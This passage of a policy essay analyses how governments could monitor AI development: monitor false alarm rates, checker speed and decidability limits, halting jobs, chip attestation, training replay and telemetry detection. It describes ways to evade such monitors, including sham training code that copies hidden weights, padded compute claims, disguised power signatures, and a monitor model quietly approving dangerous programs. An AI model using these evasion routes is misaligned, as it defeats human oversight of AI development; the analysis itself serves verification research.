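9.9 / (9.9 + 999,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1%

The table gives the same calculation for lower false alarm rates. The middle row uses MalTotal's rate on GitHub, excluding self-declared security projects. The last column assumes a reviewer spends half an hour on each flag and works eight hours a day.

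| False alarm rate | Correct flags a day | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 626 |
| 0.42% | 9.9 | 4,200 | 0.2% | 263 |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% | 7 |

A government could afford 626 reviewers, though it might struggle to find that many people who understand AI training code. The burden on developers may be the bigger problem. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a company that runs 1,000 harmless jobs a day would have about ten stopped or questioned every day. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for each real one may also start to approve flagged jobs without much thought.

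Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch only one more forbidden job every ten days, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would prevent 9,900 false alarms a day. A monitor that reads every job should therefore be designed first for a very low false alarm rate, even if it misses some violations. This tradeoff is hard to accept if a single missed job could be catastrophic.

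A second check could reduce the number of flags. If another reader had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain, and the two readers would still catch 9.8 of the ten forbidden jobs. But the mistakes would probably not be independent. A tool for controlling computers remotely looks suspicious to almost any reader, because it does what an intruder's software does. A second check would help more if it used information from outside the code, such as the developer's identity, data and explanation, but the judgment of purpose would then depend mostly on that information.

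Reading fewer jobs also helps. If a rule covers only large training runs, there might be only hundreds of jobs to read, but a rule against restricted research doesn't allow jobs to be excluded by size.

### Whether the reader must match the writer

Goertzel thought an AI Nanny could recognise a dangerous project because it would be smarter than the people building it. One objection is that a monitor able to understand the most advanced AI work would itself be an advanced and possibly dangerous AI. *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, raises the same objection to using AI to read the internal workings of other AI, calling it "a chicken-and-egg problem". It argues that weak systems would have trouble understanding those workings, while a system capable enough to succeed would probably be dangerous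 too.

The argument is weaker for source code than for a model's internals. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody designed a model's weights to be readable. The training program that Karpathy gave his agent was only 630 lines long. To understand such a program, a reader only has to match the skill of its author, even if the model it trains turns out far more capable than both. But Karpathy's agent was an AI system that changed the code, and if such authors improve, readers will have to improve with them.

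Recognising an idea may also take less ability than inventing it. Ryan and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between a model's size and its success at identifying signs of malice. A model with 4 billion weights beat one with 15 billion, and the best and worst scores came from models of nearly the same size. This is weak evidence, because they could compare only 12 models and the trend favoured larger ones. In their simpler test of detecting malicious packages, GPT-4.1 did far better than the other models. Newer models have also been better at predicting the results of AI experiments, a task closer to what a monitor of restricted research would have to do.

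Another reply is that a system's danger depends on what it can do as well as what it understands. A government could use a model that is already in wide use, give it no internet access and let it produce only a flag and a short explanation for a human reviewer. These restrictions would limit the harm the model could cause directly, but they would not guarantee honest flags. A model that quietly approved dangerous programs could do serious damage without any other powers.

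If a treaty capped the capability of AI, inspectors could use the strongest permitted model, and developers who kept to the treaty would have nothing better. Inspectors could also spend more computing power on reading an important program than its author had spent on writing it. Inspection is weakest against a secret project that already has a more capable model and uses it to write code that the inspectors' model can't follow. Under a whitelist, inspectors could refuse any program they don't understand. They could instead demand a proof that the program complies, but that would require a more exact rule than one against code "intended to make AI more capable".

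The reader can therefore recognise known methods or reject unfamiliar ones without being as capable as the writer, but it probably has to be nearly as capable to approve an unfamiliar method with good reason.

### A test that would settle the question

If two jobs have identical code and settings but different purposes, no reader, however capable, can tell them apart by reading the text. Nobody knows how common such pairs are in real AI development, but this could be measured.

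Researchers could collect tens of thousands of recent computing jobs from AI companies and universities, with their data, commit histories and results. A panel of experts would review all of this material, interview the developers and decide which jobs a proposed rule would forbid. If the experts often disagreed even then, the rule would be too vague for any monitor to apply and should be rewritten before anyone builds a detector.

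Human and AI readers would then judge the same jobs with less information. Some would see only the code. Others would also get the settings, then the comments and commit history, then the data, and finally the developer's identity and funding. The improvement at each step would show how much evidence about purpose lay outside the code. Both the AI readers and the AI systems that wrote some of the programs should range from weak to strong, to test how closely a reader's ability has to match the writer's. Separate teams should earn a reward for every forbidden job they get past the readers.

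The collection would have to be large because the false alarm rate has to be very low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a reader would have to clear about 30,000 harmless jobs without a false alarm. If a reader with only the code and settings could do that and still catch nine forbidden jobs in ten, including those from the hostile teams, it would be fair to say that purpose can be read from source code well enough for a monitor to use. If readers reached that standard only after learning who the developer was and what data the job used, inspectors would do better to start with that information.

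## How the speed of the checking tool changes the answer

A reader that passed such a test would be accurate enough to use, but a monitor also has to be fast. Its speed includes both delay, the time a developer waits between submitting a program and getting a verdict, and throughput, the number of programs the monitor can check in a day. Adding checkers increases throughput, but once there are enough to prevent a queue, only a faster checker can shorten the delay.

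### Delay and throughput

If *J* programs arrive each day and a checker needs *h* hours for each one, then

checkers needed = *J* × *h* / 24

For the million jobs a day in the earlier example, this gives:

| Time per program | Checkers working round the clock |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | About 350 |
| 30 minutes | About 21,000 |
| 5 hours | About 208,000 |

An AI system could plausibly read a short program in thirty seconds, and running 350 copies would be affordable. At the price Zhao and colleagues paid to scan GitHub, checking a million projects would cost about $2,800, or more than $26,000 by their estimate if the model had to read each project in full. A person would need something more like five hours to read a program carefully. Keeping 208,000 reviewers at work day and night would take about 625,000 people on eight-hour shifts with no days off, and far fewer people than that understand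 AI training code.

These figures assume that jobs arrive evenly. If half of them arrived in the same eight hours, the monitor would receive 62,500 an hour. At 30 seconds each, 350 checkers can clear only 42,000 an hour, so about 164,000 programs would be waiting by the end. The developer who submitted the last one would wait almost four hours for a 30-second check. The monitor would need about 520 checkers to prevent the queue, and many of them would be idle at night.

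Adding reviewers doesn't shorten a developer's wait when each job depends on the result of the one before. Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments of roughly five minutes each, building on the changes that had worked. If it ran them one at a time, a 30-second check before each would add about six hours in total. A five-hour check would add 146 days, however many reviewers the monitor employed, because the agent can't submit experiment 400 until it has the result of experiment 399. A team with 700 unrelated experiments could submit them all at once and, with enough reviewers, wait only five hours.

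### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Software companies already have a version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the main version.

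The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then the company attributed about 90% of all requests to AI. Total requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

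| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

As the amount of code grew, the typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore did not do more careful reading, and the company relied on software for much of the remaining code.

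This did no obvious damage. He and colleagues found that developers reversed merged changes about as often as before, although they call this a coarse measure of quality. It would be even coarser for a monitor of AI development, because developers reverse a change when they notice that something has gone wrong, and a forbidden training program may work exactly as they intended.

The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit how much its developers used it, so most companies have probably changed less. But a government monitor would have a harder job than the company's reviewers, who were reading their colleagues' code and could ask them about it. If developers' output keeps growing at close to this rate, human reviewers will be able to read only a small share of programs, and software will have to choose which ones.

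### How much time each harm allows

An acceptable delay depends on whether the program is already running. If it has to wait for approval, a slow check costs the developer time but lets no harm through. If it starts at once and the monitor reads the code alongside, the delay determines how much of the job is finished when the verdict arrives. The lengths in this table are illustrative:

| Job | Length | Done after 30 seconds | Done after 5 hours | Done after 1 day |
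|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a computer network | 1 minute | 50% | All | All |
| Small experiment | 5 minutes | 10% | All | All |
| Fine-tuning a model | 6 hours | 0.1% | 83% | All |
| Large training run | 30 days | 0.001% | 0.7% | 3% |

The monitor has to check an attack program before it starts or confine it to a sandbox, because even half an attack may be enough to steal passwords. A small experiment needs the same precautions if the rule is meant to stop people from learning its result. Fine-tuning leaves time for an automated check but hardly any for a careful human one. A frontier training run can take months, so a monitor could let it start, spend a day reading the code and still stop the run near the beginning.

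Three per cent of a very large training run can still be a lot of computing. The larger run in the earlier comparison of two model sizes used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If it took 30 days, it would do 4 × 10²⁴ on the first day, more than three times as many as Olmo 3's whole main training. Developers save partly trained weights during a run, so a monitor that stopped the run would also have to make sure that nobody copied them and continued training elsewhere.

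If the rule is a limit on compute, a monitor can work out its deadline exactly:

time available = limit / operations per day

With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, this run would break the rule after two and a half days, or after six hours on ten times as many chips. A five-hour review would barely finish in time, and it would be too slow if data centres grew again.

### From alarm to halt

The time needed to stop a program after the tool's verdict also matters. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs on the company's own computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

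A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the halt works. The monitoring software sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and, if not, refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software running the model keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which can be slightly out of date. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is working towards an instant halt. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again.

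The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide how to respond. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives figures for those steps as they stood in August. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

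The whole process could therefore take about an hour, of which the halt accounts for only about 1%. An hour is a negligible part of a 30-day run, but Karpathy's agent could have finished a dozen experiments in that time. Even an instant halt would save far less time than shortening the half-hours before it, which would require either better detectors or less time for people to think.

A decision can be automated when the rule is exact. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the safety measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* include training models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system automatically stops the job. Whether a model has reached the internet is a question of fact, but staff would have to judge whether a new training method makes a model dangerous.

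Control Room may also be a poor guide to stopping the main training run. OpenAI says the system covers jobs in which a model produces output, including reinforcement learning. During the main training, a model mostly processes existing text and doesn't need to request output in this way. An operator can stop such a run by, for example, shutting down the program or cutting the power, but the 35-second figure doesn't show how long that would take. A government would also be slower than a company stopping its own jobs if it had to contact the company first. A monitor that inferred the job from power use would need time to recognise it.

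Monitoring a model's activity is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Petrie and Aarne guessed that developers would find even a 5% cost increase a significant burden. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since model activity is only part of the cost of developing AI. Still, they suggest that a company worried about its own models will accept more expense than a regulator could easily impose. The expense of monitoring is also a reason to read the code first wherever that can rule out a problem at little expense.

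### What a time limit changes

Real training runs end, so a monitor could ask only whether a program will do anything forbidden within its first *T* steps, where a step is one basic operation of the computer. Unlike the halting problem, this question is decidable, because a checker can run the program for *T* steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend roughly *T* steps on at least some programs.

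The proof uses a program that asks the checker about itself and then does the opposite. For a given checker and limit, it looks like this:

```
Opposite:
    run Checker on the text of Opposite, with limit T
    if Checker answers "permitted", perform the forbidden operation
    otherwise, do nothing
```

Suppose the limit is a million steps and the checker needs only a thousand to judge Opposite. Opposite runs its own copy of the checker, which might take 3,000 steps because running one program inside another is slower. If the checker permits Opposite, Opposite then performs the forbidden operation long before reaching the limit, so the checker was wrong. If the checker forbids Opposite, Opposite does nothing and is therefore harmless, so the checker was wrong in this case too.

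The checker can be right about Opposite only by being slow. If Opposite reaches step 1,000,000 while still waiting for the verdict, it has done nothing forbidden within the limit, so the checker can correctly permit it later.

On a standard model of a computer, the theorem gives the minimum time *t* that an always-correct checker needs for Opposite:

*c* × (*t* + *ℓ*) ≥ *T* − *a*

Here *c* is the slowdown from running the checker inside another program, *ℓ* is the length of the checker's input and *a* is a small fixed number of steps. If *T* is a trillion and *c* is 10, the checker needs about 100 billion steps. That might be ten times faster than running the program, but the checker's time has to grow in proportion to the limit *T*. Opposite stays short as *T* grows, because only that number changes in its text, so a checker can't spot such programs by their length.

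The halting problem implies that every checker fails on some program if there is no time limit. This proof applies to checkers with a time limit, and Pérez-Acle tested it by building eight of them and writing a version of Opposite against each, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, one that flipped a coin and one that ran the program for half the limit. With a limit of 1,024 steps, the half-limit checker gave its verdict after 513 steps, and the version of Opposite written against it performed the forbidden operation at step 515.

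The finite memory of real computers also doesn't help much. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, so a program that hasn't misbehaved within 2^*m* steps must have returned to an earlier state and will never misbehave. A checker could in principle run the program for that many steps, but with only 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters of text, that would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. Pérez-Acle also shows that a checker which is always right about programs using *m* bits needs nearly *m* bits of memory itself. The chips that trained Olmo 3 had about 82 terabytes of memory in total, so an always-correct checker of everything that could run on them would need a comparable amount.

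### Saving time by declining or by making mistakes

A monitor that reads code can't be faster than a sandbox on every program unless it declines to judge some programs or gets some wrong. Pérez-Acle calls a trained model that classifies code "a fast checker" and points out that it must decline to judge or misjudge at least one program about its own size.

This limit applies only to the worst case. If a training program states its number of weights and tokens, a checker can read the two numbers, multiply them and finish in well under a second, even if the program would run for a month. This shortcut depends on how that particular program is written. Opposite has no feature that allows such a shortcut, and neither do many badly organised but harmless programs.

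Declining to answer is the safer choice, as long as somebody deals with the programs left over. Suppose a 30-second checker settles 99% of the million daily jobs and passes the other 10,000 to people, who spend five hours on each. The average delay is only about three and a half minutes, but the second stage needs 6,250 people working eight hours a day. If the checker declined only 0.1% of jobs, 625 people would be enough, which would save thousands of salaries. Speeding up an automatic check that already takes seconds would save almost no time.

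A hostile developer could also attack the second stage by submitting thousands of harmless programs that the fast checker can't settle, filling the queue for human review and delaying everyone else. Under pressure to clear the queue, reviewers might start approving programs as lightly as the reviewers did in the study by He and colleagues. A regulator could charge for slow reviews or limit how many each developer may request, though both measures would hurt small laboratories with unusual ideas most.

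Mistaken approvals are more dangerous than refusals, and a quick checker makes them easier for developers to find. A developer who gets a verdict every 30 seconds can try 2,880 versions of a forbidden program in a day, making small changes until one passes. With a five-hour check, the developer could try only four or five. An AI agent like Karpathy's could do the rewriting. The monitor would therefore have reason to limit repeated submissions and to have a person review any program that closely resembles one it just refused.

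With proof-carrying code, the developer does the slow work of finding evidence, and the checker only has to confirm it. But nobody knows whether every program has evidence short enough to confirm within a time limit. According to Pérez-Acle, if every program had such evidence, whether permitted or forbidden, then every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time would also have solutions that a computer can check quickly. Nobody has proved or disproved this, and most complexity theorists doubt it.

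### Faster chips on both sides

The theorem counts steps, so faster chips do not change it. They do change how long each step takes, both for the monitor and for the developer:

checking time / running time ≈ (steps to check / steps to run) × (speed of the developer's machine / speed of the monitor's machine)

If checking a program takes about as many steps as running it, a monitor with the same equipment as the developer needs about as long to check a job as the developer needs to run it. To check a 30-day job in one day, the monitor would need a machine 30 times faster than the developer's. That remains true when the next generation of chips makes both machines ten times faster. In practice, the developer will use the extra speed to run a bigger job in the same 30 days, so the monitor will have to check ten times as many steps.

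Buying 30 times as many chips would not necessarily make the monitor 30 times faster. In training, each change to the weights depends on the one before, so a computer can't do the last day's work at the same time as the first day's. More chips can share the work within each step, but they then spend more of their time exchanging results.

The monitor has an advantage when it can use better equipment than the developer. A large government data centre might take a few seconds to repeat five minutes of work done on one old chip, if the work can be split efficiently across many chips. This helps with small experiments and suspected malware, but not with the largest training runs, where the developer may own one of the fastest machines in the world.

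Methods that take far fewer steps than running the program are less sensitive to hardware. Multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens takes negligible time whether the run is small or large. The time an AI system takes to read the code also depends on the length of the text rather than the length of the run. Faster chips will speed up this reading, but they will also help AI systems write more programs that need to be read.

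### Faster checks for simpler programs

A monitor can also check code faster by limiting what developers may write, as the eBPF verifier does for extension programs in the Linux operating system. Engineers use these programs to filter network traffic or measure performance. They run inside the kernel, the core of the system, where one mistake could crash the computer. Linux checks each program when loading it, so the check has to be quick.

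The verifier follows the routes a program could take and tracks the range of values each variable could have. It rejects the program if any route might read memory the program isn't allowed to use. The program may call only certain kernel functions, and until 2019 it could not contain loops. Linux now accepts loops if the verifier can establish that they end. To limit its own running time, the verifier also rejects a program if it has worked through a million instructions without reaching a decision.

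Suppose an engineer writes a program to read the 30th byte of every network packet that arrives. The verifier rejects it, because a packet might be shorter than 30 bytes and the program would then read data outside the packet. The engineer adds a line that stops the program if the packet is shorter than 34 bytes. The verifier then accepts the program, because the 30th byte must exist whenever the program continues past that line. It would have rejected the original even on a network where every packet was long enough, because the code did not guarantee that length.

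The verifier would almost certainly reject Opposite, which would need to contain a copy of the verifier and would be much too complicated for it to analyze. The rejection might be a false alarm, but it would waste little time. Honest engineers tolerate such rejections because they can usually rewrite the program in a form the verifier accepts.

The blockchain Ethereum instead lets people write programs with few restrictions but gives each transaction a computing budget, which the user pays for, and stops the transaction when the budget runs out. Pérez-Acle points out that this makes questions about the transaction decidable, using roughly as much computing as running it. That is acceptable for a transaction that takes a fraction of a second, but it would be a poor way to screen a month of training.

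An equivalent of the eBPF verifier for AI training might accept jobs only as a completed form. The developer would choose a model design and a training method from an approved list, state the number of weights and tokens, and identify the data files and starting weights by their hashes. The monitor could check the form in less than a second, as long as the chips ran only what was on it. Any job that included the developer's own code would go to a slower review.

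Many routine jobs could probably use such a form, but much research could not. Every one of Karpathy's 700 experiments changed the training code, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's engineers needed special code to divide their model between chips. Sending all of this work to slow review would be mostly a waste if the rule covers only the size of a run. If the rule prohibits restricted research, the slow review would at least fall on the right jobs, because the monitor is looking for new methods.

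The verifier also works well in large part because its rule is exact. "Never read memory outside this block" has a precise meaning for every instruction. Still, researchers have found errors in the verifier that let a malicious program take control of the computer, and many versions of Linux now let only administrators load eBPF programs. The verifier also doesn't try to judge what a program is for, which is partly why it is quick. People have written eBPF programs that hide an intruder's activity and still pass the check, because they break none of the rules about memory.

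### What arrives after the check

Even an instant checker can read only what exists at the time of the check. A check at launch would have missed the answers that Olmo 3 produced for its own reinforcement learning, and the change that Tao and colleagues made to a coefficient partway through a run. A program can also download a data file halfway through a run, or fetch new code from another computer and execute it.

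Some of this training data is predictable in principle. If a program generates its own training examples from fixed starting weights and a fixed random seed, a monitor with enough computing power could repeat the process and get roughly the same examples, allowing for small differences between chips. But the monitor would then be doing much of the training itself, which inspecting the code was supposed to avoid. If the examples come from outside, such as users' conversations or ratings that people will give next week, the monitor can't repeat the process because the information doesn't exist yet.

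AI agents widen the gap because they write code as they work. Approving the program that Karpathy's agent started from would have meant approving whatever the agent tried over the next two days.

A regulator could require developers to fix all data and code before launch, which would rule out most reinforcement learning and nearly all work by agents. It could instead let training continue but cut the machines off from the internet, as OpenAI now does. That prevents a program from fetching outside code or data, though the model can still write its own code inside the sandbox. Or the monitor could check each new piece of code or data before the program uses it. For an agent that writes a new experiment every five minutes, a 30-second check would be tolerable, but a five-hour check would nearly stop the work.

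## Whether the inspected code is the code that runs

Even a fast and accurate checker can read only what a developer submits. A developer could show inspectors a harmless program and run a different one, or run the approved program on most of its chips and use the rest for forbidden work.

A smaller gap between the inspected code and the code that runs exists even when the developer is honest, because chips don't run source code. A compiler translates the program into kernels, which are short routines in the chip's own instructions. A malicious compiler could add instructions that aren't in the source code the inspectors read.

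### Four claims to check

Code review of the kind Scher proposes covers only part of what inspectors have to check. Baker and colleagues divide the whole problem into four claims that inspectors would need to establish, and reading the submitted code mainly helps with the second:

| Claim | How a developer could break it | Does reading the submitted code help? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work happened as declared | Submit one program and run another | A little |
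| The declared work obeys the rules | Declare something forbidden and hope nobody notices | Yes |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | Run a second job on the same chips | Hardly |
| Nobody has a hidden data centre | Train where inspectors don't look | No |

A developer has to break only one of these claims, so the inspectors' overall chance of catching a violation is roughly their chance on the claim that is hardest to check. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend overlapping checks, and describe six largely independent layers. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle cover all four claims by itself, but Baker and colleagues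 expect that developers could get round the technical layers until much more research is done.

The layers that rely on people could start sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Any engineer who knew the company had submitted the wrong program could report it. This protection weakens if a small, closely watched group can run the project, or if AI takes over most of the engineering.

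### A signed statement from the chip

Attestation would close the gap most directly, because the evidence comes from the chip that does the work. It could go like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip, where the owner can't read it.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software before running it.
3. An inspector sends a new random number, so that the owner can't reply with an old statement.
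4. The chip signs the hashes together with that number.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

Software that has passed this test could then issue a certificate for each job, stating which program and dataset produced which weights. According to Baker and colleagues, a limited version of this already exists. A developer might destroy the certificate for a forbidden job, so the chip would also keep a count that can only go up. If the count is 412 and the developer hands over 411 certificates, one is missing.

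To issue an accurate certificate, the software has to identify which numbers in the chip's memory are the weights. Different programs store them in different places, and a dishonest developer could disguise the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests recording the compiled code on the chip and matching it with the developer's source code, which would show where the weights ought to be. Attestation, which code inspection relies on, may therefore itself require code inspection.

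The security of the chip is a bigger worry. Baker and colleagues call the record of chip security features "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024 alone. Apple has done better, and few people can now break into an up-to-date iPhone by publicly known methods. But the owner of an AI chip, unlike most phone owners, may be a government with years to work on breaking it and help from a chip designer in the same country. Manufacturers also can't repair most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

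### How many chips to inspect

Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation. But most such attacks physically damage the chip, so an inspector who examined it later would probably notice. Shavit's scheme relies on examining a random sample of chips.

At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses the work, copies the weights in memory to the owner's storage and keeps a hash of them. The timing has to be random because otherwise the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. When inspectors later find the hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a training transcript that leads to them. A developer who can't do so, or whose transcript shows a forbidden run, has broken the rules.

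Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations over a year. That would take about 4,000 of the chips, or 4%. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of having done so at least once in a month. One random inspection therefore has a chance *q* of about 3.8% of finding evidence, and for *n* inspections

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

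With 60 inspections a year, the chance is about 90%. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would occupy about ten of the 100,000 chips, so inspectors would need about 24,000 inspections a year for the same chance. These figures apply only to computing beyond the legal limit, because weights saved before a run passes that limit don't prove a violation.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to detect runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips three times as fast as the H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 people if each examined a thousand. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The estimate doesn't account for a problem Shavit raises elsewhere. The same chips also do work such as climate modelling, and nobody has a simple way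 to tell which of them should be saving weights, so some would have to be exempt.

### Reading the traffic between chips

A network tap copies data as it passes along a cable. Large training runs depend on chips constantly exchanging data, so taps inside a data centre could collect a lot of evidence without relying on the chips' own security. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record random samples. Tapping each chip would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine, many of them proprietary. Taps between servers are easier to install but miss more of the data.

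The inspectors would then need to decide whether the declared program had produced the kernels and numbers they had. They could compile the declared source code and predict what the traffic should look like, or work backwards from the kernels to the program. Baker and colleagues call this "an unsolved problem".

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less ambitious scheme that taps only the links between the data centre and the outside world. A device on these links sends inspectors a hash of everything that enters or leaves, and the developer keeps the data. Later, inspectors pick hashes at random and have the developer show, in a secure facility, that the declared work produced the matching data. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. An optical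 splitter gives the developer a copy of whatever the device sends, so the device can't leak secrets unnoticed.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't directly stop a secret job, only make it hard to get the results out. That would hinder someone trying to remove a trained model, which may take up terabytes. It would do much less against restricted research, where the result can be a single sentence. They also leave it to others to decide whether the declared work is allowed.

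### Repeating part of the training

Inspectors can also use a training transcript to repeat part of the declared work. They choose a few of the intervals between one set of saved weights and the next, run the declared code on the declared data for each, and compare the result with the developer's:

‖*W* − *W′*‖ < ε

*W* is the developer's list of weights at the end of the interval, *W′* is the inspectors', and the bars stand for the distance between them. The tolerance ε allows for hardware noise. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), this noise arises partly because chips may do the same sums in a different order, which changes the rounding, and the differences build up over millions of updates. A mismatch between hashes of the finished weights would therefore not prove that the developer had run different code.

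Engineers can make training repeat more exactly, but *OVIG* (2026) warns that this can raise costs or change the conditions of the run. It instead compares gradients, the changes to the model calculated from each batch of data, and sets the tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ. *Training Witnesses* (2026) does not rely on the trainer's honesty. A second program builds a record of the training, which anyone can check using hashing steps that need little compute. The method assumes that the two programs may be working together to deceive the checker.

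If developers knew which intervals the inspectors would choose, they could run those honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026) prevents this by having the developer publish one hash of all the saved weights at the end of each pass through the data. A random number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, determines which intervals to check. The developer can then delete the saved weights that this check doesn't need, which saves a lot of storage.

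Random checks work well against large-scale fakery. If 1% of the intervals are false, 230 checks have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. But a developer who joins the records of two different jobs needs only one false interval, at the join, and random checks would almost certainly miss it. To catch this, Baker and colleagues suggest running a test that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, on every interval. Shavit adds that developers have to submit their records before they know what the tests will be, so inspectors could keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

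Reinforcement learning is harder to check. Many fake transcripts depend on a carefully arranged sequence of training data, so one of the best defences is to make the developer use the data in a random order that the inspectors can verify. That isn't possible when the model generates its own data during training.

### Why somebody still has to judge the code

A successful repeat shows that the submitted code turns the declared data into the declared weights. It doesn't show that the code does any training. Baker and colleagues describe a program that only pretends to, which might look like this beside a real one:

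```
Real training:
    for each batch of data:
        calculate how the weights should change
        change them by that amount

Sham training:
    for each batch of data:
        read the weights hidden in the batch
        replace the current weights with them
```

A developer could train a forbidden model in secret, hide its saved weights in a data file, and submit a sham program that copies those weights instead of training, along with a false account of where the model came from. When the inspectors repeated an interval of the training run, they would get the declared result. The match would be closer than an honest developer's, because copying numbers involves no rounding.

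So the inspectors have to read the code after all, but they have an easier question to answer than whether the program is dangerous. They need to know whether it is ordinary training. Baker and colleagues would make that easier still by requiring a fixed structure. One function uses the data and the weights to measure the model's error, a second calculates the gradient, and a third updates the weights using only the gradients:

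*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

In this formula, *W*ᵢ is the weights after *i* updates, the *g*'s are the gradients so far, and *u* is the update rule, which might have to fit into 10,000 characters. The inspectors would run each function in its own sandbox and could replace the second with a version they know is correct. The sham program would fail because its update rule needs access to the data. Anyone writing a cleverer fake would have to hide it in the function that measures the error, so an AI reader could concentrate on that function.

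The structure limits honest developers too, much as the eBPF verifier limits people who write extensions for Linux. Once inspectors know a program is ordinary training, they still have to decide whether the rules allow it.

### Hours that don't add up

A developer who declares one job truthfully may be running another beside it. To rule this out, inspectors can compare the declared work with the time the chips were switched on:

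chip-hours explained = declared operations / (top speed per hour × share of top speed achieved)

The last term is a problem because a chip can achieve anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of its top speed, depending on the work and on how well the engineers wrote the program. Olmo 3's main training took about 977,000 chip-hours, including restarts. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the chips achieved roughly a third of their top speed. If a dishonest developer declared the same job and the same hours but secretly reached 40%, the training would need only about 790,000 chip-hours. The remaining 190,000 would be nearly enough to train GPT-3.

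Inspectors could reject any figure below 40%, but they would then accuse honest developers whose software was just slow. The developer could also pad the submitted program with calculations whose results the program never uses, claim that the chips had done them, and use that chip time for something else. Someone would have to read the code to find the padding. Baker and colleagues conclude that such methods suit agreements under which a fairly small amount of hidden computing does little harm.

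### Watching the machine instead

A monitor could also ignore the code and look for physical signs of training. Training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as answering a user, because the chip also has to calculate how to change the weights. The work also follows a different pattern over time. Three studies in 2026 tested how well a detector could recognise training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop card to the B200 data-centre chip. The runs included training, models answering requests, and unrelated work such as video rendering. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees,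 learned from labelled examples and classified 98.2% of new recordings correctly, with a false alarm rate of 3.06%. It was more than 99% accurate on each type of chip when it had learned only from the other eight.

They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector in response. The most difficult disguises came from designers who had studied an earlier version of the detector. It caught 43–87% of these when it had not seen that type of disguise before. Once it had examples to learn from, it caught every disguise. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the detector caught at least 99.6% of it even when the disguise was new.

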